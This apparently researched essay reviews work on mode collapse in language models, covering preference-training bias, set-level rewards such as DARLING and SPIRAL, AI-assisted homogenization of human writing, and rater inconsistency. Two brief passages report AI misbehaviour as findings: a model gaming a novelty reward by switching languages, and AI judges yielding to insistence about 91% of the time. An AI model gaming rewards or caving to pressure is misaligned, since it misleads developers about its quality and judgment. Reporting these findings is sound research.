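AI judges now make many preference judgments, so training that makes models write predictably might also make them favor predictable writing. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) tested this on two small model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. Each version of the models wrote stories and judged pairs of stories from the other family.

The researchers measured how predictable each story was by calculating the surprisal of each token under the other family's base model. Fine-tuning lowered surprisal by 24.9% for Zephyr's stories and 9.2% for OLMo-2's, and preference training didn't lower it further. Under a family's own final model, however, the stories did become more predictable after preference training, so preference training may have given each family its own habits without making its writing more predictable to other models.

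The models hardly changed as judges. When Nik Khah and Bahreini asked which of two stories was better, no trained judge's estimated preference for the more predictable one grew by as much as one percentage point. With only ten prompts, they couldn't rule out a larger shift, of up to about five points for the most unequal pairs. Asking which story was "more creative" worked badly. The trained judges no longer reliably preferred a story to the same words in random order, and one chose the scrambled version 87% of the time.

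### Narrow examples

A model can lose diversity without seeing any preference data. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), Springer, Advani and colleagues at Apple and Carnegie Mellon fine-tuned a model on about 200,000 short stories, drawing the topics evenly from a list of 5, 14 or 48. The model's own stories had a narrower range when the examples covered fewer topics. In other tests, models that fitted their examples more closely, or trained on more of them, also wrote less varied stories.

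Their remedy separates what a response is about from how the model writes it. During pretraining, the model reads documents tagged with features such as topic, place and characters. During fine-tuning, it learns to write a response that fits the given tags, but it is not trained on which tags to choose. When it answers a prompt, it first generates tags, drawing on the wide range it learned in pretraining, and then writes the response.

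Springer and colleagues measured diversity by entropy, which is higher when stories are spread more evenly over more kinds. For their largest model, entropy fell from 8.56 to 6.88 with ordinary fine-tuning but was 8.30 with the tags. The tags therefore closed about 85% of the gap, compared with 73% and 56% in the two smaller models. None of these models learned from preference pairs, so preference training can't explain their loss of diversity.

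Fortier and colleagues trace the repetition further back, to the base model. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none about the five topics they tested. For four of the five, the model still favoured one image, such as a river for time. Adding a single metaphor with the favourite image raised that image's share to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. Adding a single food metaphor, such as time as a sandwich, had no such effect.

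They conclude that fine-tuning can amplify convergence but not introduce it. This is too strong. Five to seven copies of the food metaphor were enough to teach it, and Springer and colleagues changed the range of a model's stories by changing the examples. Fine-tuning seems to strengthen existing habits easily but to need more repetition to create new ones.

### The lighthouse keeper

Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, found a pattern that none of these explanations fully covers. They asked four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, to write 20,000 stories. 88.3% of the stories contained at least one of 11 words, including "Elias", "Mara", "keeper" and "lighthouse", and more than half mentioned a lighthouse.

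People rarely write such stories. "Elias" appeared 2,428 times per million words in the models' stories, but only 2.7 times in contemporary novels and 4.0 times in a sample of online fiction. Even among the stories used to train OLMo 3 after pretraining, fewer than 4% contained any of the 11 words. A bias towards text common in human writing should have produced a more ordinary name.

This doesn't refute the typicality formula. The formula sharpens whatever the reference model already favours, and a fine-tuned model may favour Elias for reasons unrelated to raters. The words were also more common in the later training data, appearing in 3.0% of the stories used for fine-tuning, 8.0% of the preferred stories in preference pairs and 10.9% of the stories used for reinforcement learning. Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred story in each pair, so we can't tell whether the judges favoured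 lighthouses or whether the rejected stories had them just as often.

### When the answer has to be JSON

The requested format can also make answers more uniform. In *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, Parikh (2026) asked 44 models for things such as the name of a tree, first as one word and then in JSON, a structured data format. With JSON, the average surprise of a model's answers, given the other models' answers, fell from 1.80 to 1.58 bits. When the prompt was just to pick a word, the share of answers that were "serendipity" rose from 41% to 64%.

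The effect was uneven, and only six models individually changed by a statistically significant amount. The models mostly became more like one another, while each model's repeated answers varied almost as much as before. XML, another format common in software, had a similar effect, but YAML and CSV had no significant effect overall, and asking for the answer in square brackets slightly increased variety. Parikh therefore suspects that training models to use software tools is a large part of the cause.

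Raters can't have caused the difference between the two formats, because the same models answered in both. They may still have influenced which answers were popular, since the most common answer was the same in both formats for 28 of the 31 categories.

### The raters' share

Preference training accounted for about 6% of the diversity lost by the end of that stage in Olmo 3 Think, 29% in the Tulu 3 poem test and 38% in Olmo 3 Instruct. These figures overstate the direct effect of human taste, because they also include amplification by the training objective and, in Olmo 3, judgments that no human made. They leave out any indirect effect of training on example answers from models that had learned from human preferences. Nobody has measured that effect, and it could be large.

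On this evidence, raters' preference for familiar text is a secondary cause of mode collapse. It probably accounts directly for well under a third of the lost diversity in these open models. Its share could be larger in a model that relies heavily on human comparisons, uses a low β and writes short answers. We don't know how much of the effect depends on raters judging one response at a time.

A direct test would train two copies of the same fine-tuned model, one on ordinary human preferences and the other on pairs chosen so that the preferred response was, on average, no more typical than the rejected one. If the second copy kept more of its diversity, the difference would measure how much diversity the first had lost to typicality bias.

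## How can a model be trained on the value of a set?

To reward a model for variety, developers need to replace the single-response score r(x, y) with a set reward R(x, y₁, …, yₖ). This is one score for k responses to the same prompt, and it can depend on how they differ. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) gives the general training goal, which is to maximise the average of R when the model writes the k responses independently.

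Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2025) point out in *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* that if R is just the average of the single scores, maximising it is the same as ordinary training. They use the term "set reinforcement learning" only where no fixed reward for single responses would give the same average for every possible model. The earlier example with two answers meets this condition when a repeat is worth nothing, because two draws are then worth 9 + 20p − 19p² on average, where p is the chance of answer A. The average of any single-response reward is a straight line in p. Unless that line is flat, it is highest at one end, where the model always gives the same answer. The p² term moves the maximum to about p = 0.53, where the model gives both answers.

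A set reward may not favour variety either. One common choice is the score of the best response in the set. The simplest version is pass@k, which is 1 if at least one of k attempts is correct and 0 otherwise. If the coffee joke has the highest score of any response, no set can earn a higher reward than five copies of it. Rewarding the best of k encourages variety only when no single answer is reliably right, so it suits hard mathematics problems better than jokes.

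### A formula for the value of a set

Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, propose a formula that does penalise repeats. They designed it to test models, not to train them. They imagine a user who reads one response and then asks for another with probability q, which they call patience. The value of k responses is

(1 − q) / (1 − q^k) × Σ q^(i−1) × new(i) × u(i)

Here u(i) is the quality of the i-th response, from 1 to 10, and new(i) is 1 if the response differs in kind from all earlier ones and 0 otherwise. The weight q^(i−1) is the chance that the user reaches the i-th response. The fraction in front rescales the total so that k different responses of quality 10 score 10.

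With q = 0.8, the first three responses have weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64. Suppose a model tells a coffee joke of quality 10, repeats it, and then tells a chicken joke of quality 9. The repeat adds nothing, so the sum is 10 + 5.76 = 15.76, which rescales to about 6.5. Three copies of the coffee joke would score 4.1. Telling the chicken joke second instead of third would raise the score from 6.5 to 7.0, because more users would still be reading.

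As q approaches 0, so does every weight after the first, and the fraction in front approaches 1. The first response is always new, so the formula reduces to u(1), the quality of one response. Ordinary evaluation is therefore the special case in which nobody asks for a second answer.

The researchers sampled ten responses to each of 1,100 prompts from each of 20 models, which are now old. GPT-4o gave an average of 2.88 different kinds of answer per prompt and scored 3.27, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.76 and scored 2.36. Ten copies of one perfect answer would score 2.24. The smallest Llama model gave the most kinds, 6.74, but scored only 2.81 because many of its answers were poor.

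Nobody judged a whole set for this benchmark. Zhang and colleagues labelled 1,100 pairs of responses by whether someone who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other. They trained a classifier on 1,000 of these pairs, and it matched their labels on 79% of the other 100. A reward model supplied the quality scores, and the researchers themselves set patience at 0.8 and the value of a repeat at zero.

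### Dividing the credit

A learning algorithm raises or lowers the probability of each response, so it has to turn one score for the set into a signal for each member. It could give every member the full score, but then a repeat in a good set would be reinforced as much as the response that made the set varied. This error averages out only over many sets.

Leave-one-out credit is more precise. Each response's credit is the score of the full set minus the score of the set without that response. Suppose again that a model tells the coffee joke twice and the chicken joke once, the jokes are worth 10 and 9, and a repeat is worth nothing. If we ignore patience to keep the sums simple, the set is worth 19.

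- Without the first coffee joke, the set is still worth 19, so that joke's credit is 0.
- Without the second coffee joke, the set is also worth 19, so its credit is 0 too.
- Without the chicken joke, the set is worth 10, so the chicken joke's credit is 9.

Neither coffee joke gets any credit, because removing just one of them doesn't lower the set's value. If the set had only one coffee joke, that joke would get the full 10.

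*Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) uses another method, which compares small sets drawn from a larger batch. The three jokes make three possible pairs. The pair of coffee jokes is worth 10 and each mixed pair is worth 19, so the average is 16. The coffee pair is 6 below average, and each mixed pair is 3 above. A joke's credit is the average of these differences across the pairs that contain it.

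| How credit is divided | Each coffee joke | Chicken joke |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores, minus their average | +0.33 | −0.67 |
| Full set score for every member | 19 | 19 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 9 |
| Average over pairs | −1.5 | +3 |

Ordinary training, in the first row, makes the chicken joke less likely because it scores slightly below the coffee joke. The last two methods make the chicken joke more likely.

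Shared credit and leave-one-out credit train a model toward the same goal, but with different amounts of noise. Leave-one-out subtracts an amount that doesn't depend on the response receiving the credit, so the average direction of training stays the same. Hamid and colleagues treat shared credit as the defining feature of set reinforcement learning, and Orney and colleagues rule out leave-one-out credit for that reason, but the distinction matters less than they suggest.

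The credit formula also shows that pass@k has little effect once the model succeeds often. Orney and colleagues calculate that a correct attempt in a set of n earns a credit of (1 − s)^n, where s is the model's success rate. For sets of four, the credit is 0.66 when the model succeeds 10% of the time but only 0.06 when it succeeds half the time.

### Multiplying quality by variety

In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) multiply each response's quality score by the share of the other responses that differ from it in meaning. They identify which responses differ with a classifier trained on NoveltyBench's labels. In the example, each coffee joke differs from one of the other two jokes, so its score is 10 × 1/2 = 5. The chicken joke differs from both, so its score stays at 9.

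They named this method DARLING and compared it with GRPO, the standard algorithm it builds on. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. The last two columns are win rates on two sets of test prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Training | Kinds of answer in ten | AlpacaEval | ArenaHard, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 5.28 | 31.9% | 7.1% |
| GRPO | 2.08 | 48.7% | 61.1% |
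| GRPO without rescaling | 2.28 | 52.6% | 68.1% |
| DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% | 68.8% |

DARLING restored the variety that GRPO had removed and also raised quality, but most of the gain in quality didn't come from its reward for variety. GRPO normally divides rewards by their spread within each group, which magnifies trivial differences between responses. DARLING drops this step. Dropping it from GRPO without adding the reward for variety produced more than half of the quality gain on AlpacaEval and nearly all of it in creative writing, but almost none of the gain in variety.

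On ArenaHard's hard prompts, quality fell from 33.9% with GRPO to 31.1% with DARLING, although the margins of error overlap. The larger Llama 3.3 70B improved in both diversity, from 2.31 to 4.26 kinds of answer, and quality, from 73.3% to 80.4% on AlpacaEval. When asked for a single shop to try for a leather wallet, the original 70B model answered "Amazon" all four times. After DARLING, it named Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice.

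The classifiers used to reward variety in training and to measure it afterwards had learned from the same labels, so part of the measured gain may reflect what those classifiers happen to count as different. This problem was obvious when Li and colleagues rewarded unusual word sequences instead. On mathematics problems, the model often earned the reward by switching languages or remarking on how hard the problem was.

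Hamid and colleagues' polychromic objectives also multiply quality by variety, but for the set as a whole. The set's score is its average quality times its variety, which is the number of different kinds of response divided by the total number of responses. Every response in the set gets credit for that score, so a bad response can be rewarded. Suppose three out of four responses give the same correct answer and the fourth gives a different correct answer. The set scores 1 × 2/4 = 0.50. Replacing one of the repeats with a wrong answer of a new kind raises the score to 3/4 × 3/4, or about 0.56.

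Hamid and colleagues want this effect because a failed attempt at a new strategy may eventually lead to a successful one. It would be a fault in a chatbot, where the user would get nonsense instead of a repeated answer. DARLING avoids it because a response with zero quality gets no reward, however unusual it is.

The researchers tested their method on small models that moved around a grid or found triangles in a network. On the simplest grid task, it succeeded 80.2% of the time, compared with 46.2% for PPO, a standard algorithm, and 73.0% for an older one. On two of the five grid tasks, it did marginally worse than a version of the older algorithm that had an added incentive to explore. It found slightly fewer valid triangles than PPO, but more distinct ones.

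*Poly-EPO* applies the same objective to Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on mathematics problems. For each problem, an AI judge sorts eight solutions by strategy. Pass@k was up to 20% higher with this method. With GRPO, the trained model did worse than the untrained one once each had 32 attempts.

### Adding a bonus, or letting the task decide

*SetPO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses leave-one-out credit for variety alone and adds it to the ordinary training signal. It scores the variety of a set as the average of −log(1 + m) over its members, where m is a response's average similarity to the others. If the two coffee jokes have a similarity of 1 to each other and the chicken joke has a similarity of 0 to both, each coffee joke gets a credit of −0.27 and the chicken joke gets +0.42.

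Since the bonus is added, a wrong answer can earn it just by being unusual. Even so, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with the bonus solved 52.8% of problems on a single attempt across six mathematics tests, compared with 47.2% after GRPO alone. Adding the bonus to DAPO, a stronger algorithm, produced a smaller gain (51.7% to 53.8%). In Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, a 3B model found at least two different solutions to 415 puzzles, up from 351, and averaged 3.5 solutions to those puzzles instead of 2.3.

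In *SPIRAL* (Hamid, Orney and colleagues, 2026), a model makes several attempts at a problem, then reads a set of them and writes a final answer. The set's reward is how often the final answer is correct, with no measure of variety. Each attempt's credit is the average reward of the sets that contain it. A failed attempt can still earn credit if it contains a useful idea, and a duplicate earns less credit only if it leaves the model with less to use in the final answer.

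On mathematics problems, with the same amount of training compute, SPIRAL was up to 11 times as efficient as GRPO at turning repeated attempts into solved problems, and it scored up to 15% higher when the models could combine their attempts. When the models made only one long attempt, the two methods did about equally well.

### Several answers in one response

A developer can avoid dividing credit by having the model put several answers in one response. If the prompt asks for five jokes, the response y is the whole list, so an ordinary rating of that response is a judgment of the set. A rater can see any repeats in the list, and an ordinary reward model can detect them because its input includes all five jokes.

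The model can also plan its answers together, which would raise the value from 14.3 to the full 19 in the earlier two-draw example. Verbalized Sampling does this through the prompt alone.

In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers at once. They rewarded it for each correct answer, and gave a further reward if all three answers were different. They compared this model with one trained to give a single answer, which they either sampled three times or prompted for three answers.

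| Task | Measure | Trained for one, sampled three times | Trained for one, prompted for three | Trained for three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | Correct answers per set | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| | Accuracy of one answer | 50% | 42% | 42% |
| Questions with missing information | Correct answers per set | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| | Accuracy of one answer | 19% | 17% | 19% |
| Programming | Correct answers per set | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.35 |
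| | Accuracy of one answer | 29% | 35% | 49% |

For lists, single-answer accuracy means the accuracy of the first answer. In diagnosis it fell by eight points, which would matter to a patient whose doctor read only the first suggestion. Asking the single-answer model for three diagnoses led to the same fall, so the list format, rather than the new reward, may have caused it. When the researchers also trained the models to state their confidence, the fall was larger, from 55% to 43%. In programming, accuracy rose sharply. Lists also used fewer tokens, because the model reasoned once for all three answers. A set of diagnoses took an average of 677 tokens instead of 1,191.

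Asking a model to list several answers, without any extra training, affects quality differently depending on the model. In *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, Troshin, Saparina and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3 models list several solutions to school mathematics problems. For the 8B model, the share of distinct word sequences rose from 44.5% to 73.1%, while accuracy fell from 91% to 90%. For a 4B model designed for long reasoning, accuracy fell from 89% to 73%.

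The rise in variety is partly an artefact of smaller sets, which have less room for repetition. The 8B model's lists averaged 2.8 usable solutions, compared with 4.2 from separate sampling. But when Troshin and colleagues asked the same model for one new solution at a time and showed it the earlier ones, it produced 4.9 solutions with a score of 63.4% and no loss of accuracy.

Training a model on lists directly benefits only users who receive lists. A user who asks for one joke may still get the one the model produces most often, unless the developer has the model write five and shows the user only one, chosen at random.

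### Where the value of variety comes from

None of these rewards came from people's verdicts on sets.

| Method | What earns reward | How credit is divided | What judges variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARLING | Quality × share of other responses that differ | Each response has its own reward | A classifier trained on researchers' labels for pairs |
| Polychromic objectives | Average quality × share of different kinds | Members share the set's score; *Poly-EPO* averages over sets | A fixed rule or an AI judge |
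| SetPO | Correctness plus a variety bonus | Leave-one-out for the bonus | Computed similarity in meaning |
| Multi-answer training | Number of correct answers in the list | The list is one response | A rule against repeats |
| SPIRAL | A correct final answer | Average over the sets containing an attempt | No separate judge |

DARLING, polychromic objectives and SetPO are all based on the assumption that variety is valuable, and each uses a formula to set its value. Multi-answer training requires the answers to differ. SPIRAL comes closest to measuring the value of variety, because it rewards different attempts more only if they lead to better answers. But it judges the answers with an answer key, and no such key exists for how much better five different jokes are than one joke told five times.

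In *Creative Preference Optimization*, Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025) assembled more than 200,000 human-written responses with people's creativity ratings. Each rating applies to a single response, so even a collection this large doesn't settle how to train a model on the value of a set. To train for diversity, the researchers calculated how far each preferred response was from the others in meaning and gave more weight to the distant ones.

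### Learning the value of a set from people

No one seems to have published a reward model trained on human comparisons of whole sets of responses, though a company could have built one privately. Published reward models generally score single items. For instance, *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) assumes that a preference between two images depends on the quality of each and not on any interaction between them.

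The closest attempt is *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (2024), which trains on preferences between groups of responses. In its example, a user requests a picture of a software engineer. There may be no reason to prefer a picture of a woman to one of a man, but there can be a reason to prefer a group that includes both. The method adapts DPO, which scores a response by how much more probable training has made it. A group's score is the average of its members' scores.

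An average can't represent a preference for variety, for the same reason a sum can't. If raters always preferred one coffee joke and one chicken joke to two copies of either, and the two comparisons were equally common, the best compromise would be to give both jokes the same score. Training would then preserve the reference model's odds, so the output wouldn't get narrower, but it wouldn't get more varied either.

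A set reward model would therefore need a term for how the responses relate to one another. The Bradley–Terry formula itself can stay the same, with the scores of two sets, R(S) and R(T), in place of r(a) and r(b). The simplest useful version of R adds up the single scores and subtracts a charge for similarity:

R(S) = sum of r(y) over the set − c × sum of the similarities between all pairs in the set

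If each joke scores 1 and c is 1, two copies of a joke are worth 2 − 1 = 1 and two unrelated jokes are worth 2. No sum of single scores could reproduce these values. Developers could estimate c from human choices. If raters chose two different jokes over two copies of an equally good one 73% of the time, c would be about 1. If they chose each set half the time, c would be zero, meaning that raters did not penalize repetition. A language model given the whole set could learn subtler relationships, but would need much more data.

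Collecting that data would be slow, because comparing two sets of four means reading eight responses per verdict instead of two. InstructGPT's raters sometimes read nine responses before ranking them, so the load isn't unrealistic. To get more from the same reading, a developer could ask for several verdicts on the same eight responses, which can be split into two sets of four in 35 ways. A rater's verdicts on these splits would partly repeat each other, so they would provide less information than the same number of verdicts on fresh responses.

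The number of possible sets also grows quickly. Eight responses form 28 pairs but 70 sets of four, which can be paired for comparison in 2,415 ways. Raters would need to see only a small sample if the reward model could generalise to the rest. The training algorithm wouldn't have to score every set either, because Orney and colleagues proved that a random selection of sets gives the right training signal on average.

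That proof assumes that the order of the responses doesn't affect a set's score. Hamid and colleagues acknowledge that this may be false for SPIRAL, because a language model's final answer can depend on which attempt it reads first. They extended the proof to ordered sets, but eight responses make 1,680 ordered sets of four, compared with 70 unordered ones. Human raters may also give too much weight to the first response, or notice a repeat more easily when the copies are adjacent. Shuffling the responses for each rater would average out these effects. But if users will read the responses in a fixed order, raters should see them in that order, because users may stop reading before they reach a good response.

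## Which judgment should count when the formats disagree?

A rater can approve the coffee joke each time it appears alone and reject a set of five copies without contradiction, because the rater is judging the joke in one case and the collection in the other. A developer training a model on these judgments still has to decide which should count for more, and that depends on whether people will see the responses one at a time or together.

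### Four ways to receive a response

| Situation | What one user sees | Who could notice a repeat | Judgment that matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person asks once | One response | Nobody | A single response or a pair |
| One person asks for options | Several responses together | The user, immediately | The whole set |
| One person returns over months | Several responses, far apart | The user, if they remember | The next response, given the earlier ones and the time since |
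| Many people ask the same thing | One response each | Someone who sees many users' responses | A single response for each user, and the collection for everyone else affected |

Single judgments work well when a user wants one response. Someone who wants one joke gains nothing from the jokes the model might have told instead, so the developer should look for the joke most likely to please. Set judgments work equally well when a user asks for options, because the rater and the user both read the whole list at once.

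A returning user's experience is harder to reproduce, since reading five jokes side by side is very different from hearing them over five months. A closer match would be to show the rater an earlier joke, state how long ago the user heard it, and ask which of two new jokes should come next. The rater would then take the user's history into account while still judging single responses.

When many people ask for the same thing, the responses can affect each user differently from everyone else. For jokes told to strangers, only the effect on each user matters, because nobody is worse off if a stranger has heard the same joke. Similar responses are more of a problem if thousands of students hand in essays built on the same argument or hundreds of new companies choose the same name.

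A model often can't tell these situations apart. "Tell me a joke about coffee" is the same prompt whether it comes from someone who will never ask again or from one of a million people asking that day, and a model with no memory of past conversations can't recognise a returning user. Only a request for options is obvious from its wording, so developers can train on set judgments for those requests without changing how the model answers the others. For an ordinary request, they have to weigh the situations by how common each one is and how much a repeated answer would matter.

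### Better alone, more alike together

The main argument for set judgments is that only they can reflect repetition. When users see several responses, a developer who relies on ratings of single responses, however many, has to guess the value of a second copy of the same response.

When users see only one response each, a million of them can get the same good answer and each will be satisfied, as will each rater who judges it. Any harm from the sameness falls on people who encounter many of the answers, and the usual rating task doesn't collect their judgments.

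Studies of people who write with AI show how this can happen. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had 293 people each write an eight-sentence story. Some worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people each read about six stories, one at a time, and rated them before learning whether the writer had used AI. They rated stories from the group allowed up to five ideas 8.1% higher than unaided stories for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness, which covered how suitable and publishable a story was.

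The stories from writers with access to AI ideas were also more alike. Doshi and Hauser measured each story's similarity to the average of the others in its group, on a 100-point scale. Access to AI ideas raised this similarity by 0.7 to 0.9 points, about a tenth of the full range among unaided stories. Readers therefore gave higher novelty ratings to stories from the more uniform group, which is possible because each reader saw so few of them. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, because each writer does better with AI but writers as a group produce a narrower range of stories.

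*Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) calls the pattern a genuine paradox. It is less puzzling if a text's value depends partly on what other people have written, because a reader who judges one text at a time can't take that into account.

Later research supports the finding but suggests the effect is modest. De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 results from 19 studies and found a small, consistent increase in similarity. The conference paper *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026) estimates the increase at a third of a standard deviation. If we compared a random text written with AI to a random unaided text, then about 59% of the time the AI-assisted text would be closer to the rest of its group than the unaided text would be to its own.

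How much AI help reduces variety depends largely on who supplies the ideas. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) asked 644 people to write metaphors for experiences such as sitting through a boring class. Those who received metaphors from GPT-4o produced the most similar set. Those who wrote their own metaphor and used GPT-4o only to help explain it produced metaphors about as varied as those of people working alone. But their metaphors and explanations taken together were more alike, so the AI had still made part of the writing more uniform.

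A separate panel of 351 people rated the metaphors without knowing who had used AI. Dong and Yakura conclude that writers have a private incentive to choose the method that narrows the collection. Their results support this more clearly for non-native speakers of English. These writers' ratings for aptness and explanation rose by 3.7 points out of 100 when they received ideas, but did not rise significantly when they received only explanations. Native speakers gained about three points either way, but their ratings for novelty and surprise rose more with ideas (4.8 points) than with explanations alone (2.9).

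In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), stories passed through six stages of planning, writing, reviewing and revising, with a different person or a fresh copy of GPT-4 Turbo at each stage. Readers rated the all-AI stories 5.10 for creativity on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.35 for the all-human ones. But the all-AI stories scored 0.19 for diversity, compared with 0.53 for the all-human ones. When a person wrote the plan and AI did the rest, the stories were rated as creative as the all-AI ones and were more varied. When a person only revised the AI's work, the stories were also more varied but were rated less creative.

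Letting AI take the lead doesn't always improve the individual text. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, Hosanagar and Ahn (2026) had 285 students write one 1,000-word story alone and another with ChatGPT 3.5, an older model. Students who only approved or rejected the AI's work at every stage wrote stories that were more alike than those of students who did their own planning. Their change in quality ratings was also 0.43 points worse, on a seven-point scale, than that of students who worked alongside the AI throughout. But writers can use AI help and still produce varied stories. In *Diverse AI personas can mitigate the homogenization effect in human-AI collaborative ideation*, an extension of Doshi and Hauser's experiment, writers could draw on 300 plots generated with ten different AI personas, and their stories remained varied.

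Doshi and Hauser, Dong and Yakura, and Li and colleagues all measured sameness by computer and asked people to rate individual texts. Their studies show that ratings of single texts can rise while a collection becomes more uniform, but not how much readers lose as a result.

That loss matters because adding variety means giving some people a less valuable response. Suppose a thousand writers ask for a story idea, and each would get 10 points of value from idea A and 9 from idea B. Giving B to half of them reduces their total value by 500 points, which is worthwhile only if the extra variety is worth more than 500 points to readers and to the writers as a group. Ratings of single ideas can measure the reduction but not the benefit of variety. Set judgments could help measure that benefit, provided raters know each idea will go to a different writer.

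### When a narrower judgment is better

Read and colleagues held that broad bracketing generally, but not always, leads to better choices. Self-control may be one reason for the exceptions, because a limit of one biscuit a day is harder to evade than a limit of thirty a month. Koch and Nafziger (2016) studied how people set such goals and whether they judge progress in narrow or broad mental accounts.

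Raters don't face that temptation, but a broad judgment can also go wrong if the rater misjudges how the consequences combine. This is a serious problem for returning users. A rater reads in a minute what the user will receive over months, so time contraction, the error from the snack experiments, could lead the rater to ask for too much variety. A rater might reject a second coffee joke that the user, five months later, would have enjoyed or would not even have remembered. Training on that judgment would replace a favourite with something the user likes less.

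Showing the rater how much time has passed might help, but the user's own reaction at the time is better evidence. Developers could record whether returning users object to a repeat or ask for something new, though this would miss people who got bored and stopped using the product.

Set judgments can also lead to worse answers for people who ask only once. Suppose three possible diagnoses have a 60%, a 20% and a 10% chance of being right. A doctor who reads all three will see the right one 90% of the time, so a rater has good reason to prefer this list to three copies of the first diagnosis. But suppose the developer uses that preference to train a model for people who see only one diagnosis. If the model learns to give each of the three equally often, it will be right 30% of the time, while always giving the first would be right 60% of the time.

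The same problem arises on a larger scale when many people ask the same question. People who want medical advice should all get the best available answer, even if that means a million identical answers. For story ideas, some loss of individual quality may be acceptable in exchange for variety, but the people who receive the weaker ideas are worse off, while others get most of the benefit. A developer who wants variety can limit this loss by varying only among answers that are almost equally good.

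Neither objection has much force when a user asks for options, because the user, like the rater, reads the responses together. A rater might still accept a poor response because it differs from the others, so the developer would also need to check the quality of each response.

### Is there a preference to recover?

The arguments so far assume that raters have preferences and that the right format would reveal them. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is often untrue. It draws on survey research going back to Converse (1964), who found that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question again months later. Some answered without having an opinion, which researchers call a non-attitude. Others may have formed a preference on the spot from whatever the question brought to mind, which is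 called a constructed preference.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both in two public datasets that use 100-point scales. In PRISM, people scored AI responses, and in PluriHarms they scored how harmful a prompt was. When the same person scored two very similar items in PRISM, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases. One participant scored the same reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100.

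The equivalent figure for PluriHarms was 36%, but this overstates the inconsistency, because many of the paired prompts differed in meaning and deserved different scores. Among prompts that meant the same thing, 29% of the paired scores differed by more than 15 points, and 17% by more than 30. One person scored two requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and 0.

Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 inconsistent judgments of identical exchanges in PRISM and attributed 57% to non-attitudes and 32% to constructed preferences. They distinguished the two partly by content, reasoning that a routine greeting gives nobody a basis for a preference. Their finding that every inconsistency about generic content was a non-attitude therefore follows largely from the definition.

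The inconsistency can change what a dataset appears to show about people's values. Removing the least consistent annotators from PluriHarms reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of annotators also gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this to mean that unstable judgments tend to be more permissive. The scale may explain part of the difference, since someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model.

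Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested for choice blindness, the failure to notice that someone has switched one's choice for another. In the original experiments, which used photographs of faces, people noticed only 13% of the switches at the time. Wu had 50 online workers each compare 20 pairs of AI responses. On four of the 20 trials, the next page presented the response they had rejected as their choice and asked them to explain why they had chosen it.

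Workers pointed out the switch in 18 of the 200 trials (9%), and 39 of the 50 workers never did. One chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate", even though it said that Lucifer was a planet.

Workers may still have had a real preference in the other 91% of trials. In 34.5% of all switched trials, they didn't report the switch but gave an explanation that fitted their original choice. The explanation fitted the substituted response in 21% and was too vague to match either in 35.5%. The page showed only one response, so workers had to remember what they had read. Some may have noticed the switch and said nothing. Wu made the switch after workers had chosen, so it didn't change their recorded preferences.

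AI judges had a different weakness. Nine of the 15 models that Wu tested almost always objected when told that they had preferred the response they had rejected. But when Wu reported the models' choices correctly and insisted that the rejected response was much better, the typical model gave in about 91% of the time.

These findings matter most when raters face close calls. If a rater has no settled preference between two good jokes, neither format can reveal one, and the format may influence the rater's answer. A person who asks for one joke loses little if the rater chose almost at random. The harm comes later, when training makes the model consistently favor what the rater only weakly preferred.

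The objection is weaker when raters judge a set for repetition. Whether a list contains the same joke five times is a fact, and a developer can find out from users whether the repeats were useful, so raters don't need a prior opinion about the list. They are much less likely to have a settled opinion about how similar the answers to a million strangers should be, because few people have ever had to think about it. Their judgments about that may therefore depend heavily on how the developer words the question.

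### What a rater's verdict is for

If raters don't always have preferences to reveal, a developer needs some other reason to follow their verdicts. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three possible roles for raters. In the extension model, they apply the designers' own judgment to cases the designers don't have time to decide. In the evidence model, they provide information about something independent of the designers, such as a fact or a community's tastes. In the authority model, they decide the matter as representatives of the public, and the designers have reason to comply even if they disagree.

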